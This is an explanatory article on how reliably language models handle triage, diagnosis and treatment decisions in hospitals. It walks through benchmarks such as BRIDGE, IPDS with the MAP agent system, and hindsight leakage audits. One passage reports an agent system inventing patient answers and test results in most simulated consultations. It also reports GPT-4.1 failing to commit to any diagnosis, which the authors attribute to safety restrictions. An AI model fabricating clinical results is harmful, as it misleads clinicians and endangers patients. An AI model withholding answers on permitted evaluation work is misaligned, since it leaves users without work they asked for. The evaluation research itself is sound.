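# How reliable language models are at triage, diagnosis and treatment decisions for hospital patients

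## Decisions in a hospital admission and how models are tested on them

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and responds in text. Given a patient's record, it can suggest how urgent the case is, which department should take the patient, what the illness probably is and what to do next. Clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians but leaves the decision to them, has existed for decades, but older systems mostly handled one narrow question each. An LLM can read the free text in the electronic health record (the hospital's digital file of notes, test results, orders and codes) and attempt all of these decisions without separate training for any of them.

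Published scores range from above 95% to below 50%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that variation comes from which decision the researchers tested, what information they gave the model and how they counted its errors.

### One patient, from the door to the ward

Ruth, a hypothetical 67-year-old patient, walks into an emergency department with pain in her upper abdomen. Within minutes, a triage nurse decides how long she can safely wait. Many departments make this decision, called acuity triage, with the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Level 1 is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and level 2 is for high-risk patients who should not wait. Levels 3 to 5 are for stable patients, sorted by how many tests and treatments the nurse expects them to need.

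The nurse has little information to work with. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026), which draws on a pool of about 117,600 visits to a children's hospital, gives a fair picture of what a triage record contains: the main complaint, the nurse's short note, vital signs, examination findings, past illnesses and the ESI level that staff chose. Ruth's record would mention pain since last night, vomiting twice, a pulse of 112 and gallstones two years ago. She will need blood tests and a scan, which would put her at ESI level 3, but a pulse above 100 is a reason to consider level 2, and the nurse chooses that level.

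An emergency physician then forms a working diagnosis. At half past eight the physician has Ruth's account and an examination, but no test results. Her symptoms could fit an inflamed gallbladder, an inflamed pancreas, an ulcer or a heart attack, which sometimes causes pain in the upper abdomen. By ten the heart tracing is normal, the blood test for pancreatitis is strongly positive and an ultrasound shows gallstones. The working diagnosis is now pancreatitis caused by a gallstone.

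The physician ordered fluids and pain relief while four diagnoses were still possible, and withheld antibiotics, which do not help an uninfected pancreas.

At eleven the physician asks for a bed for Ruth and proposes a department, and a doctor on that team accepts or refuses her. Surgery could take her because her gallbladder will have to come out, gastroenterology because the stone may need removing through an endoscope, and intensive care if she gets much sicker. Some hospitals make a version of this choice at the front desk, and some papers call that triage too, so a "triage accuracy" figure may measure judgments of urgency or choices of department.

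By six the next morning Ruth has a high fever and her blood pressure is falling. The ward doctor reassesses her, suspects an infection behind a stone stuck in the bile duct, starts antibiotics and calls for urgent drainage. The previous evening's diagnosis was reasonable given what was known then. When Ruth goes home, a doctor will write a discharge summary that names the infected duct near the top, although nobody knew about it when she arrived.

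### What a model receives and returns

To test a model on one of these decisions, researchers write a prompt based on one moment in the admission. The prompt contains an instruction, the part of the record the model may see and, usually, the required answer format. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers), includes its prompts in full. In one task, the model receives the history, examination findings and radiology reports of a real patient with acute abdominal pain. It must pick the most likely of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The model must return one line naming the condition, with no explanation, and a script compares that line with the reference answer. If the script cannot read the line, it substitutes one of the four conditions at random.

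Ruth's physician had a harder job than a model has in the test, where someone else has already taken the history, chosen the scan and written up the findings. The answer is always one of four diagnoses, none of which is a heart attack.

Researchers can make the task more realistic by asking the model for an open-ended list of diagnoses, asking it for orders instead of a diagnosis, or giving it the record a piece at a time. Each of these choices affects the score, as does the source of the cases.

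### Exams, vignettes, replayed records and live use

Exam questions are the easiest test material to obtain. Researchers take them from tests such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), where the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and exactly one option is correct. A good score shows medical knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares judging a model on exams alone to judging a driver by the written test on traffic rules.

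A case vignette is a short patient story that a clinician writes, or edits from a real case, for a test. Researchers can give the same story to several models and doctors, and can build in the difficulty they want to study. But the writer decides which details the reader gets. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language software for emergency care, reports that in vignette-style triage tests, general-purpose LLMs have matched emergency staff without triage training but not professionally trained raters.

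In a replayed-record test, the researcher cuts off a real patient's file at a chosen moment, asks the model for the decision and compares its answer with what the staff recorded. Many such tests use MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The records keep the abbreviations, gaps and contradictions of real notes. However, anything left in from after the cutoff can give the answer away, and the reference answer is only as good as the staff's judgement that day. The patient also can't respond to what the model recommends, so if it ordered a scan that Ruth never had, there would be no result to show it.

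In live use, clinicians work with the model while treating patients, and researchers measure the results. This is the most informative kind of test and the rarest. Of the 46 papers in the survey, 24 used old records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and one collected data alongside live care. None reported a system in use in an emergency department.

### How to read a score

Accuracy, the share of answers that match the reference, is the most common measure, but it is a poor one for emergencies. Suppose 100 people arrive, ten of them with emergencies, and a model sorts them as follows.

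| | Model: emergency | Model: can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Really an emergency** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Really can wait** | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The model is right about 90 of the 100 patients (2 emergencies and 88 others), so its accuracy is 90%, even though it sent eight of the ten emergencies to the waiting room. A program that sent every patient there would also be 90% accurate.

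Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the model catches, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly lets wait, 88 of 90, or 98%. The eight missed emergencies were under-triaged, meaning rated less urgent than the reference, and the two false alarms were over-triaged. The under-triage rate can be reported as 8% of all patients or 80% of emergencies, so it is hard to interpret without its denominator. Another model might catch nine of the ten emergencies but raise 15 false alarms. Its accuracy would be lower, at 84%, but its sensitivity would be 90%, and most hospitals would surely prefer it. How many false alarms are acceptable for each extra emergency caught depends on the consequences of each error.

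Diagnosis needs a different measure because a physician works from a list of possibilities. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the model's first k answers. If a model lists gallbladder inflammation, then pancreatitis, then an ulcer for Ruth at ten o'clock, it is wrong on top-1 but right on top-3. Top-k accuracy never falls as k grows, so a top-10 score from one study and a top-1 score from another are not comparable.

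Urgency levels have an order, and plain accuracy ignores it: rating a level 2 patient as a 3 counts the same as rating that patient a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) repairs this by penalising each disagreement by the square of its distance, and then correcting for chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of patients whom the reference puts at level $i$ and the model at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the reference and the model each used the levels as often as they do now, but independently of each other. A miss by one level has weight 1 and a miss by three levels has weight 9. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. With only two levels, as in the table, the observed disagreement is 0.10 and the chance disagreement is 0.132, so kappa is about 0.24. The program that makes everybody wait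 scores 0 and the model with 15 false alarms scores 0.45, so kappa reverses the ranking that accuracy gave. But kappa is also limited, because it penalizes under-triage and over-triage equally when they are off by the same number of levels.

Researchers often label kappa values of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, used kappa to compare triage from completed records with triage during conversations still in progress. They gave six LLMs nurse-patient conversations, 425 written by an LLM and 50 by clinicians, and asked for an ESI level at five points in each conversation. Agreement was moderate to substantial on completed records, but only fair to moderate at each of the five points for every model.

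Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that is 90% confident in its answers for 50 patients but correct for only 35 is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a doctor who relies on its confidence will double-check too few answers.

### The gap between exams and clinical text

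*BRIDGE* is the broadest test so far of whether exam results carry over to clinical text. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in 2026, a year after the first version appeared. In the paper, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scores 44.2 on BRIDGE, about 48 points below the 92 it scored on USMLE questions in an earlier study. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 44.8 on BRIDGE. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the benchmark, combines the two models' results in its announcement, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, where it reports that the best LLM scored as high as 92 on medical exams and only 44.8% on the benchmark.

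What the 44.8 measures is less obvious. Wu and colleagues assembled 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages and ran 95 models on them. Of the tasks, 68 come from health records or case reports and 19 from online consultations between patients and doctors. They fall into eight types:

- sorting a text into categories, such as a diagnosis or a risk level
- judging how similar two texts are
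- judging whether one statement follows from another
- assigning standard medical codes
- finding medical terms in a note
- finding events together with their details, such as a drug and its dose
- answering questions
- writing summaries

The overall score averages three measures. Sorting tasks use accuracy. Tasks that extract items from a note use F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. Summaries and answers use ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that the model's text shares with a reference text, so a sound summary that is worded differently gets a low score. An overall score of 44.8 therefore does not mean that the model solved 44.8% of the tasks or was right about 44.8% of patients. There is also no clinicians' score to compare it with.

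Scores on individual tasks are more useful. On the public leaderboard of *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 95.4 on the four abdominal diagnoses (240 test cases), 66.6 on choosing a department from Chinese online consultations (5,037 cases), and 1.35 on assigning codes to Spanish tumour reports. On the yes-or-no question of whether each of 1,000 intensive-care patients would die in hospital, it scores 32.9, well below a coin toss, while Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scores 87.1. Since most such patients survive, a model that always answered "no" would probably also do well, the same problem as with the 100 patients described earlier.

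Few of the 87 tasks are decisions that Ruth's nurse or doctors had to make. None involves assigning an emergency urgency level, and most of the treatment tasks involve extracting drugs, doses, procedures and side effects from text. The diagnosis and prognosis tasks are the most like bedside decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 74.8 on them. *BRIDGE* is therefore good evidence that an exam score does not predict performance across the whole range of hospital text work, but much weaker evidence that models get most diagnoses wrong.

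*Beyond Benchmarks* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with similar results, tested open-weight models on ten tasks, most of them built from one Chinese hospital's records. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 93.2 on the Chinese licensing exam, 94.2 on filling in clinical forms and 26.6 on staging tumours (working out how far a cancer has spread). The model did as well on form-filling as on the exam, so real records alone did not lower its score, which dropped when the task required harder judgement.

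The prompt also affects scores. When Wu and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the best result in the paper. Telling models to reason step by step helped only 11 of the 95.

### Old models in new papers

By April 2026 the leaderboard covered 107 models, and Gemma 4 31B led with a score of 46.7 without solved examples. The commercial models named on it are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to 2.5, all of which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. The delay comes partly from ordinary publishing time and partly from privacy law, which restricts the services to which researchers may send patient records. Wu and colleagues ran commercial models only through cloud accounts that their hospitals had approved, and left out OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because of limits on access and resources. Li and colleagues excluded commercial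 services altogether.

A published score is therefore hard to use without the model's name, the date, and the number and source of the cases. A 2024 model's failure may be gone in its successors, but someone has to rerun the test to find out. Newer models don't fix a flaw in the test itself. One could score 99 on the four abdominal diagnoses, and the test would still not have required it to consider the heart, as Ruth's case does.

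## A benchmark that covers department, diagnosis and treatment together

Most benchmarks test a single decision, but the Inpatient Pathway Decision Support benchmark (IPDS) tests which department should take each patient, what kind of disease the patient has, and which treatment fits. In *MAP*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) built it from 51,274 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, and ran ten language models on it. They also tested their own system, which scored 78.1% on diagnosis and beat three doctors on a sample of cases. How much these results mean for patients depends on what "department", "diagnosis" and "treatment" stand for in the data.

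### What the three labels record

Chen and colleagues kept each patient's first admission and dropped patients without a radiology report. They took each patient's gender, race, language and marital status, the medical history from the discharge summary, and the radiology report. They deleted any history unrelated to the scan. The listed inputs don't include the complaint that brought the patient in, the vital signs or the blood results, so a model works without most of what Ruth's triage nurse had. They held out 1,000 cases for testing and used the other 50,274 for training.

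The correct answers come from three fields in the hospital's records.

| Task in IPDS | Options | Field in MIMIC-IV | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 9 | `first_careunit` | The first type of intensive care unit that cared for the patient |
| Diagnosis | 17 | `icd_code` | The disease codes on the hospital's bill, which Chen and colleagues sorted into broad groups |
| Treatment | 16 | `curr_service` | The hospital service looking after the patient |

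Suppose Ruth moves from the ward to intensive care when her blood pressure falls on the second morning. Her "triage" answer in IPDS would be the type of that intensive care unit, not the ward that accepted her the evening before, because MIMIC's *The icustays table* defines the field as the first intensive care unit type of the stay. If she had stayed on the ward, she could not be in IPDS, because the field exists only for patients who reached one of these units. IPDS therefore can't show whether a model can identify which patients need intensive care, which is the question that matters most when beds are short.

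Bed shortages also affect the treatment labels. MIMIC's *services*, the documentation for the field underlying those labels, states that a patient may be in one type of unit but under the care of another unit's team, for reasons including a lack of beds. A model can't infer from a scan report which unit had a free bed. Three of the nine options are a medical, a surgical and a mixed medical-surgical unit. Chen and colleagues accept that these overlap but defend them as reflecting how the hospital actually uses its units.

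The diagnosis label comes from billing codes. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, trained staff read the signed notes after discharge and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Chen and colleagues then sorted 1,298 disease labels into 17 groups, such as "diseases of the digestive system". That group includes an inflamed pancreas, an inflamed gallbladder and an ulcer, so a model could mistake one for another in Ruth's case and still be marked correct. It would have to rule out a heart attack, which is in the circulatory group. These groups are crude, but they are an improvement on a test with four abdominal diagnoses.

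Billing rules can move a patient between groups. If Ruth's doctors write "sepsis" in her notes, MIMIC's coding rule puts the infectious agent first on the bill and sepsis second. Her main category could then become infectious disease even though her illness has not changed.

Her "treatment" would be "general medical treatment" or "general surgical treatment", depending on which team accepted her. Fluids, antibiotics and bile duct drainage are not options. Because the field names a team, the treatment task resembles choosing a department more than the triage task does.

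One of the 16 options also seems to be an error. The IPDS list follows MIMIC's service codes in reverse alphabetical order, from vascular surgery (VSURG) to cardiac medicine (CMED). The seventh option, where the code OMED belongs, is "orthopedic treatment", but MIMIC describes OMED as oncologic medicine, the non-surgical care of cancer. Descriptions of the table from 2021 expanded the code as orthopaedic medicine, and the mistake probably started there. If this is an error, a model that correctly recognises a cancer patient has to choose "orthopedic treatment" to be marked correct.

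### The scores, and the models behind them

The accuracies of five of the models on the 1,000 test cases were as follows.

| Model | Triage (9 options) | Diagnosis (17) | Treatment (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 60.3% | 49.3% | 64.8% |
| HuatuoGPT2-13B | 58.4% | 53.0% | 67.2% |
| Meditron-70B | 57.0% | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | 51.8% | 47.5% | 58.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on IPDS | 63.2% | 63.0% | 71.5% |

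LLaMA3 is Meta's general-purpose model family, and HuatuoGPT2, Meditron and Clinical-Camel are models that their developers trained further on medical text. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, its adjustable values. With 1,000 cases, a score near 50% has a margin of about three points either way, so the diagnosis scores in the first three rows are hard to tell apart. Medical training hardly improved the results, even for Meditron, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

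Fine-tuning the model on the benchmark's own cases added almost 14 points on diagnosis, 7 on treatment and only 3 on triage. This is roughly what one would expect if the training mostly taught the model how this hospital classifies its patients. A model can learn coding habits from 50,000 examples because they follow rules, but not which beds will be free on a given night.

LLaMA3-70B scored 68.08% on diagnosis without fine-tuning, higher than any of them. The figure is odd, because a percentage of 1,000 cases can have at most one decimal place. If it is right, using a stronger general model helped more than specialising or fine-tuning a small one, and newer and larger models would probably have scored higher.

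Meta released LLaMA3 in 2024, and the three medical models in the table date from 2023. Chen and colleagues say they could not use GPT-4 because MIMIC's terms forbid sending its data to outside services such as OpenAI's. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, does forbid sending the data through OpenAI's own interface, but its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested other routes to the same models, including Microsoft's Azure service with human review switched off. PhysioNet's stricter *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends models that researchers run themselves, and accepts cloud services only if they retain none of the data. Teams can still use large open-weight models under this guidance, as Li and colleagues did with Qwen3-235B.

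The table is therefore poor evidence about the models a hospital would consider buying in late 2026.

### How MAP reaches 78.1%

Chen and colleagues designed MAP (Multi-Agent Inpatient Pathways) for IPDS. An agent is a language model given a role, instructions and sometimes tools. MAP has four agents, all built on LLaMA3-8B. A triage agent picks the unit, a diagnosis agent uses that choice and the patient's record to pick the disease group, and a treatment agent picks the service. A "chief agent" supervises the other three.

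Three modules support the agents:

- Record review compares each item in the medical history with the radiology report, using a smaller language model that turns medical text into numbers. It discards items whose similarity to the report falls below a threshold.
- Retrieval searches a library of real clinical cases and British treatment guidelines for the ten documents most similar to the patient's record, and adds them to the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained this search on the IPDS training cases and left the language model itself unchanged.
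- Expert guidance is the chief agent's job. It checks the diagnosis agent's reasoning against the library, points out what the agent overlooked and tells it to reconsider.

*MAP*, a preprint by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), includes a worked example. A woman has a long medical history that includes hepatitis B from a blood transfusion, and her chest X-ray suggests bleeding in the lungs. LLaMA3-8B focused on the hepatitis in her history and answered "infectious diseases". Meditron-70B listed four categories. MAP set the history aside as unrelated to the bleeding, so its record review worked as intended here. But the X-ray report also describes a breathing tube and central lines already in place, so a radiologist wrote it well into her intensive care, when her doctors knew far more than they did on her arrival.

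Plain LLaMA3-8B scored 49.3% on diagnosis, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B scored 63.0%, and MAP, which uses the same underlying model, scored 78.1%. Chen and colleagues credit the three modules for the gain. But the chief agent works only during training, so at test time MAP is three copies of a small model run in sequence, with a filter before them and a search engine that finds similar cases. Much of the gain probably comes from the search. If the library's cases carry their labels, the search gives MAP the labels of similar patients, which would greatly help it, or a doctor, reproduce one hospital's labels.

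### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Chen and colleagues let models and doctors give up to three answers on the diagnosis and treatment tasks, arguing that doctors usually weigh several possibilities. This is reasonable, but it means that 78.1% is a top-3 score.

How much the two extra guesses help depends on the reference answers. A program that picks one of 17 categories at random hits a single correct one about 6% of the time, and with three different picks about 18%. But the 2025 preprint describes taking the three highest-priority codes for each patient. If these fall into three different categories and one match is enough, three random picks succeed with probability

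$$1-\frac{14}{17}\times\frac{13}{16}\times\frac{12}{15}\approx 0.46$$

The fractions are the chances that the first, second and third picks all miss. Under that rule, random guessing would score up to 46%, and LLaMA3-8B's 49.3% would be barely better. Under the stricter rule, with a single correct category, 49.3% is well above chance. It is unclear from the published article which rule applies, and the meaning of every diagnosis score in the table depends on it.

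Two of the categories are also nearly the same. D1 is "Symptoms, signs, and abnormal clinical and laboratory findings, not elsewhere classified", and D2 has the same name without "not elsewhere classified". Chen and colleagues explain that D1 is for findings without a definite diagnosis yet, and D2 for well-documented findings that nobody has assigned to a specific disease. A doctor would struggle to apply that distinction to a real patient. MIMIC holds codes from two editions of the ICD, and the pair may be left over from merging them. A model that puts a patient in D1 instead of D2 is marked wrong, but no clinician would care about the mistake. D1 has one of the highest error rates, perhaps partly because of this.

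### Three doctors and 100 cases

Chen and colleagues also gave 100 cases from the test set to three board-certified clinicians from different hospitals, with 5, 10 and 15 years of experience. The clinicians worked alone, saw the same notes as the models and ranked up to three diagnoses per case. MAP scored nine points higher than the clinicians. The 2025 preprint had reported a lead of 10 to 12 points.

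MAP's nine-point lead on 100 cases amounts to nine patients, and a single score near 80% on that many cases has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The lead may be real, but it is small, and MAP was trained on 50,274 cases from the hospital whose labels it had to match, while the clinicians had written definitions of the categories. The most experienced clinician's errors clustered in D1 and in infectious diseases, where the answer depends heavily on coding conventions. This is some evidence that the clinicians lost points on coding rather than medicine.

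The two plain language models, LLaMA3-8B and HuatuoGPT2-13B, trailed MAP by 27 to 30 points, so the doctors beat them by about 20 points on the same task.

Chen and colleagues also measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), on which 1 is perfect agreement. MAP scored 0.81 against the reference labels, and the three clinicians scored 0.80, 0.67 and 0.68. ICC is meant for quantities such as blood pressure, where 120 is closer to 125 than to 180, but disease categories have no such order. If the calculation used the category numbers, it treated confusing digestive disease (D13) with circulatory disease (D14) as a small error and confusing D1 with D17 as a large one, only because of how the categories were numbered.

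### The Shanghai records

Chen and colleagues then tested MAP on patients from another country. They randomly selected 150 inpatient records from 2022 to 2024 at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, where one of the authors works. Two senior clinicians there assigned the IPDS categories by hand from the confirmed discharge diagnoses. The team translated the Chinese notes with Google Translate, had bilingual experts correct the translations, and ran MAP without further training.

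MAP got 80.67% of the Shanghai diagnoses right, slightly more than in Boston. Nearly every other model also improved, some by a lot (HuatuoGPT2-13B went from 53.0% to 68.67%). Models usually lose accuracy at a new hospital, and these also had to handle translated notes and different recording habits. For example, the IPDS scheme classes severe pneumonia as a respiratory disease, but Shanghai clinicians often treat it as an infection. The general rise therefore suggests that the Shanghai sample was easier or was scored differently. Fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B scored 75.33%, so MAP's lead over it fell from 15 points to 5, or eight patients (121 right against 113).

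The other columns of the Shanghai results are stranger. Chen and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, the simple form of the chance-corrected agreement described earlier, in which every disagreement counts equally. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement, which here is just accuracy, and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_e=\frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

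Accuracy and kappa together therefore reveal the chance agreement. For MAP, accuracy is 0.8067 and kappa is 0.6042:

$$p_e=\frac{0.8067-0.6042}{1-0.6042}=\frac{0.2025}{0.3958}\approx 0.51$$

With 17 equally common categories, chance agreement would be 1 in 17, or about 6%. An accuracy of 80.67% would then give a kappa of about 0.79. The same calculation on other rows gives nearly the same result.

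| Model, Shanghai records | Accuracy | Kappa (×100) | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 52.67% | 5.08 | 50% |
| Meditron-70B | 58.00% | 14.92 | 51% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 72.00% | 43.12 | 51% |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | 75.33% | 49.83 | 51% |
| MAP | 80.67% | 60.42 | 51% |

Chance agreement near 50% is possible with 17 categories if one of them dominates. For example, if about 70% of the patients had digestive disease and a model gave that answer about 70% of the time, the two would agree by chance about half the time. But a program that always answered "digestive" would then score 70%, higher than most of the models in the comparison. It is also very unlikely that ten models of such different quality would show the same chance agreement, because it depends on how often each model gives each answer.

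A simpler explanation is that the scores describe a question with two possible answers, each correct for about half of the patients. The specificity of 54.5% that Chen and colleagues report for LLaMA3-8B supports this. The model got 71 of the 150 patients wrong. If it gave one answer per patient, each wrong answer would be a false positive for one category. With 16 incorrect categories per patient, there are 2,400 chances for a false positive, so specificity should be about 97%. Even with three answers per patient, it would stay above 80%.

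In nine of the ten rows, accuracy also equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, within rounding, as it must when there are two groups of equal size. The match isn't perfect, since two exactly equal groups would give MAP a kappa of 61.3, not 60.4. But Chen and colleagues describe a task with 17 categories, and these figures don't look like results from such a task. Until somebody explains them, the 80.67% is weak support for the claim that MAP works in other health systems.

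### The authors' answer

Chen and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They say the goal is to assist hospital operations, and concede that high accuracy on a fixed set of labels "does not equate to superior clinical reasoning compared to human doctors". They consider consistent matching of the labels valuable for automated triage, billing codes and planning beds and staff, where variation between people causes trouble. The preprint used stronger wording, crediting MAP with "significant clinical compliance", which the 2026 article replaces with "alignment with operational protocols".

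The IPDS categories suit billing. Coders work after discharge with the full notes, which is close to the situation in IPDS, and a program that reproduces their categories could save them time. But real bills need specific codes, and the 17 groups in IPDS are much broader.

The answer works less well for triage and planning. A bed manager needs the prediction before the patient has a bed, but the history in IPDS comes from the discharge summary, written at the end of the stay. For that job, MAP should also be compared with the older, cheaper statistical classifiers that hospitals can train on their own records, but Chen and colleagues compared it only with other language models and with the clinicians. The benchmark is still useful because it is public, large and covers many specialties, but its diagnosis and treatment scores measure how well a system predicts administrative categories.

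### Whether teams of agents help elsewhere

MAP's result might still be evidence for its design, in which several agents divide the work. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose agent systems with single models. Their main system was OpenManus, an open-source framework that plans in steps, searches the web and runs code. They built it on Meta's Llama-4 and compared it with Llama-4 alone.

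In one part of the test, the system played a doctor talking with another language model, which played the patient and supplied test results on request. After at most 20 turns, the system had to name a diagnosis without a list to choose from. On 200 cases from MIMIC-IV, Llama-4 alone was right 21% or 24% of the time (the article gives both figures). OpenManus scored 24.0%, a version with instructions to act as a physician's assistant 28.0%, and one with extra encouragement to use its tools 27.5%. On 214 cases from exam questions, Llama-4 scored 51.4% and the best version 60.3%. None of these gains was statistically significant.

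On the MIMIC-IV cases, the version with extra tool use processed about 217,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per patient, compared with 15,000 for Llama-4 alone, and took 92.5 seconds instead of 25. In 197 of the 200 cases, it assumed an answer the patient had not given or invented the result of a test it had not requested. A filter caught 447 of the 525 inventions, but the rest influenced the diagnosis in a third of the cases. Accuracy was no lower in the affected cases, and Liu and colleagues speculate that the inventions may have prompted the system to ask more questions.

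GPT-4.1's scores varied greatly with the test format. It scored 1.0% on the MIMIC-IV conversations, mostly because it reached the end of them without committing to a diagnosis, which Liu and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's safety restrictions. On 862 hard multiple-choice questions, where it only had to pick an option, it scored 28.8%, ahead of Llama-4's 23.2%.

OpenManus scored 30.3% on those questions, significantly better than Llama-4, but used roughly 100 times as many tokens. Its lead over GPT-4.1 could easily be due to chance, and Manus, a commercial agent system, scored only 16.1%. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, which also uses hard exam-style questions, reports more favourable results for agents. In its experiments, agent designs and models with built-in step-by-step reasoning each improved accuracy, and OpenAI's o3-mini combined with an agent framework scored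 highest.

Dividing the work can also help when there is a lot of it. In a study Mount Sinai announced under the title *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, a coordinating agent gave each worker agent one retrieval, extraction or drug-dosing task. With five tasks at once, the team was right 90.6% of the time and a single agent 73.1%. With 80 at once, the team fell to 65.3% and the single agent to 16.6%. The team also used up to 65 times fewer tokens, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, presumably because each worker read only its own task while the single agent had to keep all the tasks in its context.

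MAP does not have that kind of workload, since it answers three short questions per patient. Chen and colleagues tested removing the record review, the retrieval or the guidance, but isolating the effect of the teamwork would require comparing MAP with a single LLaMA3-8B that has the same ten retrieved documents in its prompt. If that model scored close to 78%, it would suggest that a hospital could get most of the benefit by giving one model good reference cases, without the agents.

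## How test cases built from old records give away the answer

Many other benchmarks, like IPDS, take their patient histories from discharge summaries, partly because MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote while they were still deciding. Some details in a discharge summary are there only because the writer knew the diagnosis, and they make the case easier for a model than it was for the doctor who first saw the patient. This problem, called hindsight leakage, makes models score higher than they would on new patients.

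The crudest leak comes from the diagnosis codes that hospitals record for billing. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained simple statistical models to predict which MIMIC-IV patients would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the best model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 97.6% of the time. The codes it relied on included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, so no doctor could have used the prediction. Ramadan and colleagues then checked 100 much-cited studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs.

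Language models mostly read free text, where leakage is harder to spot than in a list of codes.

### From Ruth's file to a test case

Suppose researchers want to turn Ruth's admission into a test in which a model orders examinations and then names the diagnosis. They take the correct answer from her billing codes and the opening text from the history in her discharge summary, often shortened by an LLM. When the model orders an examination that Ruth had, they give it the recorded result. When it orders one she never had, some benchmarks return no result. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in its benchmark, MIMIC-CDM. Other benchmarks use a second LLM, the simulator, to invent a result that fits the case.

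The known diagnosis can reach the model by three routes:

- The simulator may have the diagnosis in its instructions. In SDBench, a benchmark from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini supplies the results and holds the whole case file, including the final diagnosis.
- The simulator may read the patient's later history. If Ruth's history mentions the drainage of her bile duct, the simulator could invent blood results typical of a blocked duct without any line that names the diagnosis.
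- The model under test reads an opening text that somebody wrote or shortened after the diagnosis.

Benchmark builders have mostly guarded against revealing the name of the diagnosis. They instruct simulators not to state it, and DiagGym, a 2025 training environment based on MIMIC-IV, excludes opening texts that contain it.

### Four versions of the same patient

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measures the three routes separately. Its audit, HindAudit, covers 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, one per patient, in the 50 most common diagnosis groups, with at most 600 cases per group. It excludes injuries, mental illness and patients who probably arrived with a diagnosis, such as transfers from other hospitals.

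To test the opening text, they prepared four versions of each case:

- the patient's sex and main complaint
- an arrival record, which adds the triage nurse's vital signs, pain score and urgency level, and the patient's allergies, past illnesses and family history
- a benchmark-style summary of the patient's state before reaching hospital, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B wrote under DiagGym's instructions and which had to pass DiagGym's check for the name of the diagnosis
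- the full history from the discharge summary

Four LLMs then read one version at a time and ranked the five most likely of the 50 groups. The table shows how often each model's first choice was correct on the 1,053 test cases with both a triage record and a summary that passed the check. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

| | Sex and complaint | Arrival record | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
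|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.5% | 24.4% | 39.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B, Microsoft) | 27.3% | 26.7% | 41.9% | 47.2% |
| **Mean of the four** | **25.2%** | **25.4%** | **39.7%** | **45.3%** |
| Mean, diagnosis terms deleted | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| Mean, 1,091 other patients | 23.5% | 25.0% | 36.2% | 43.1% |

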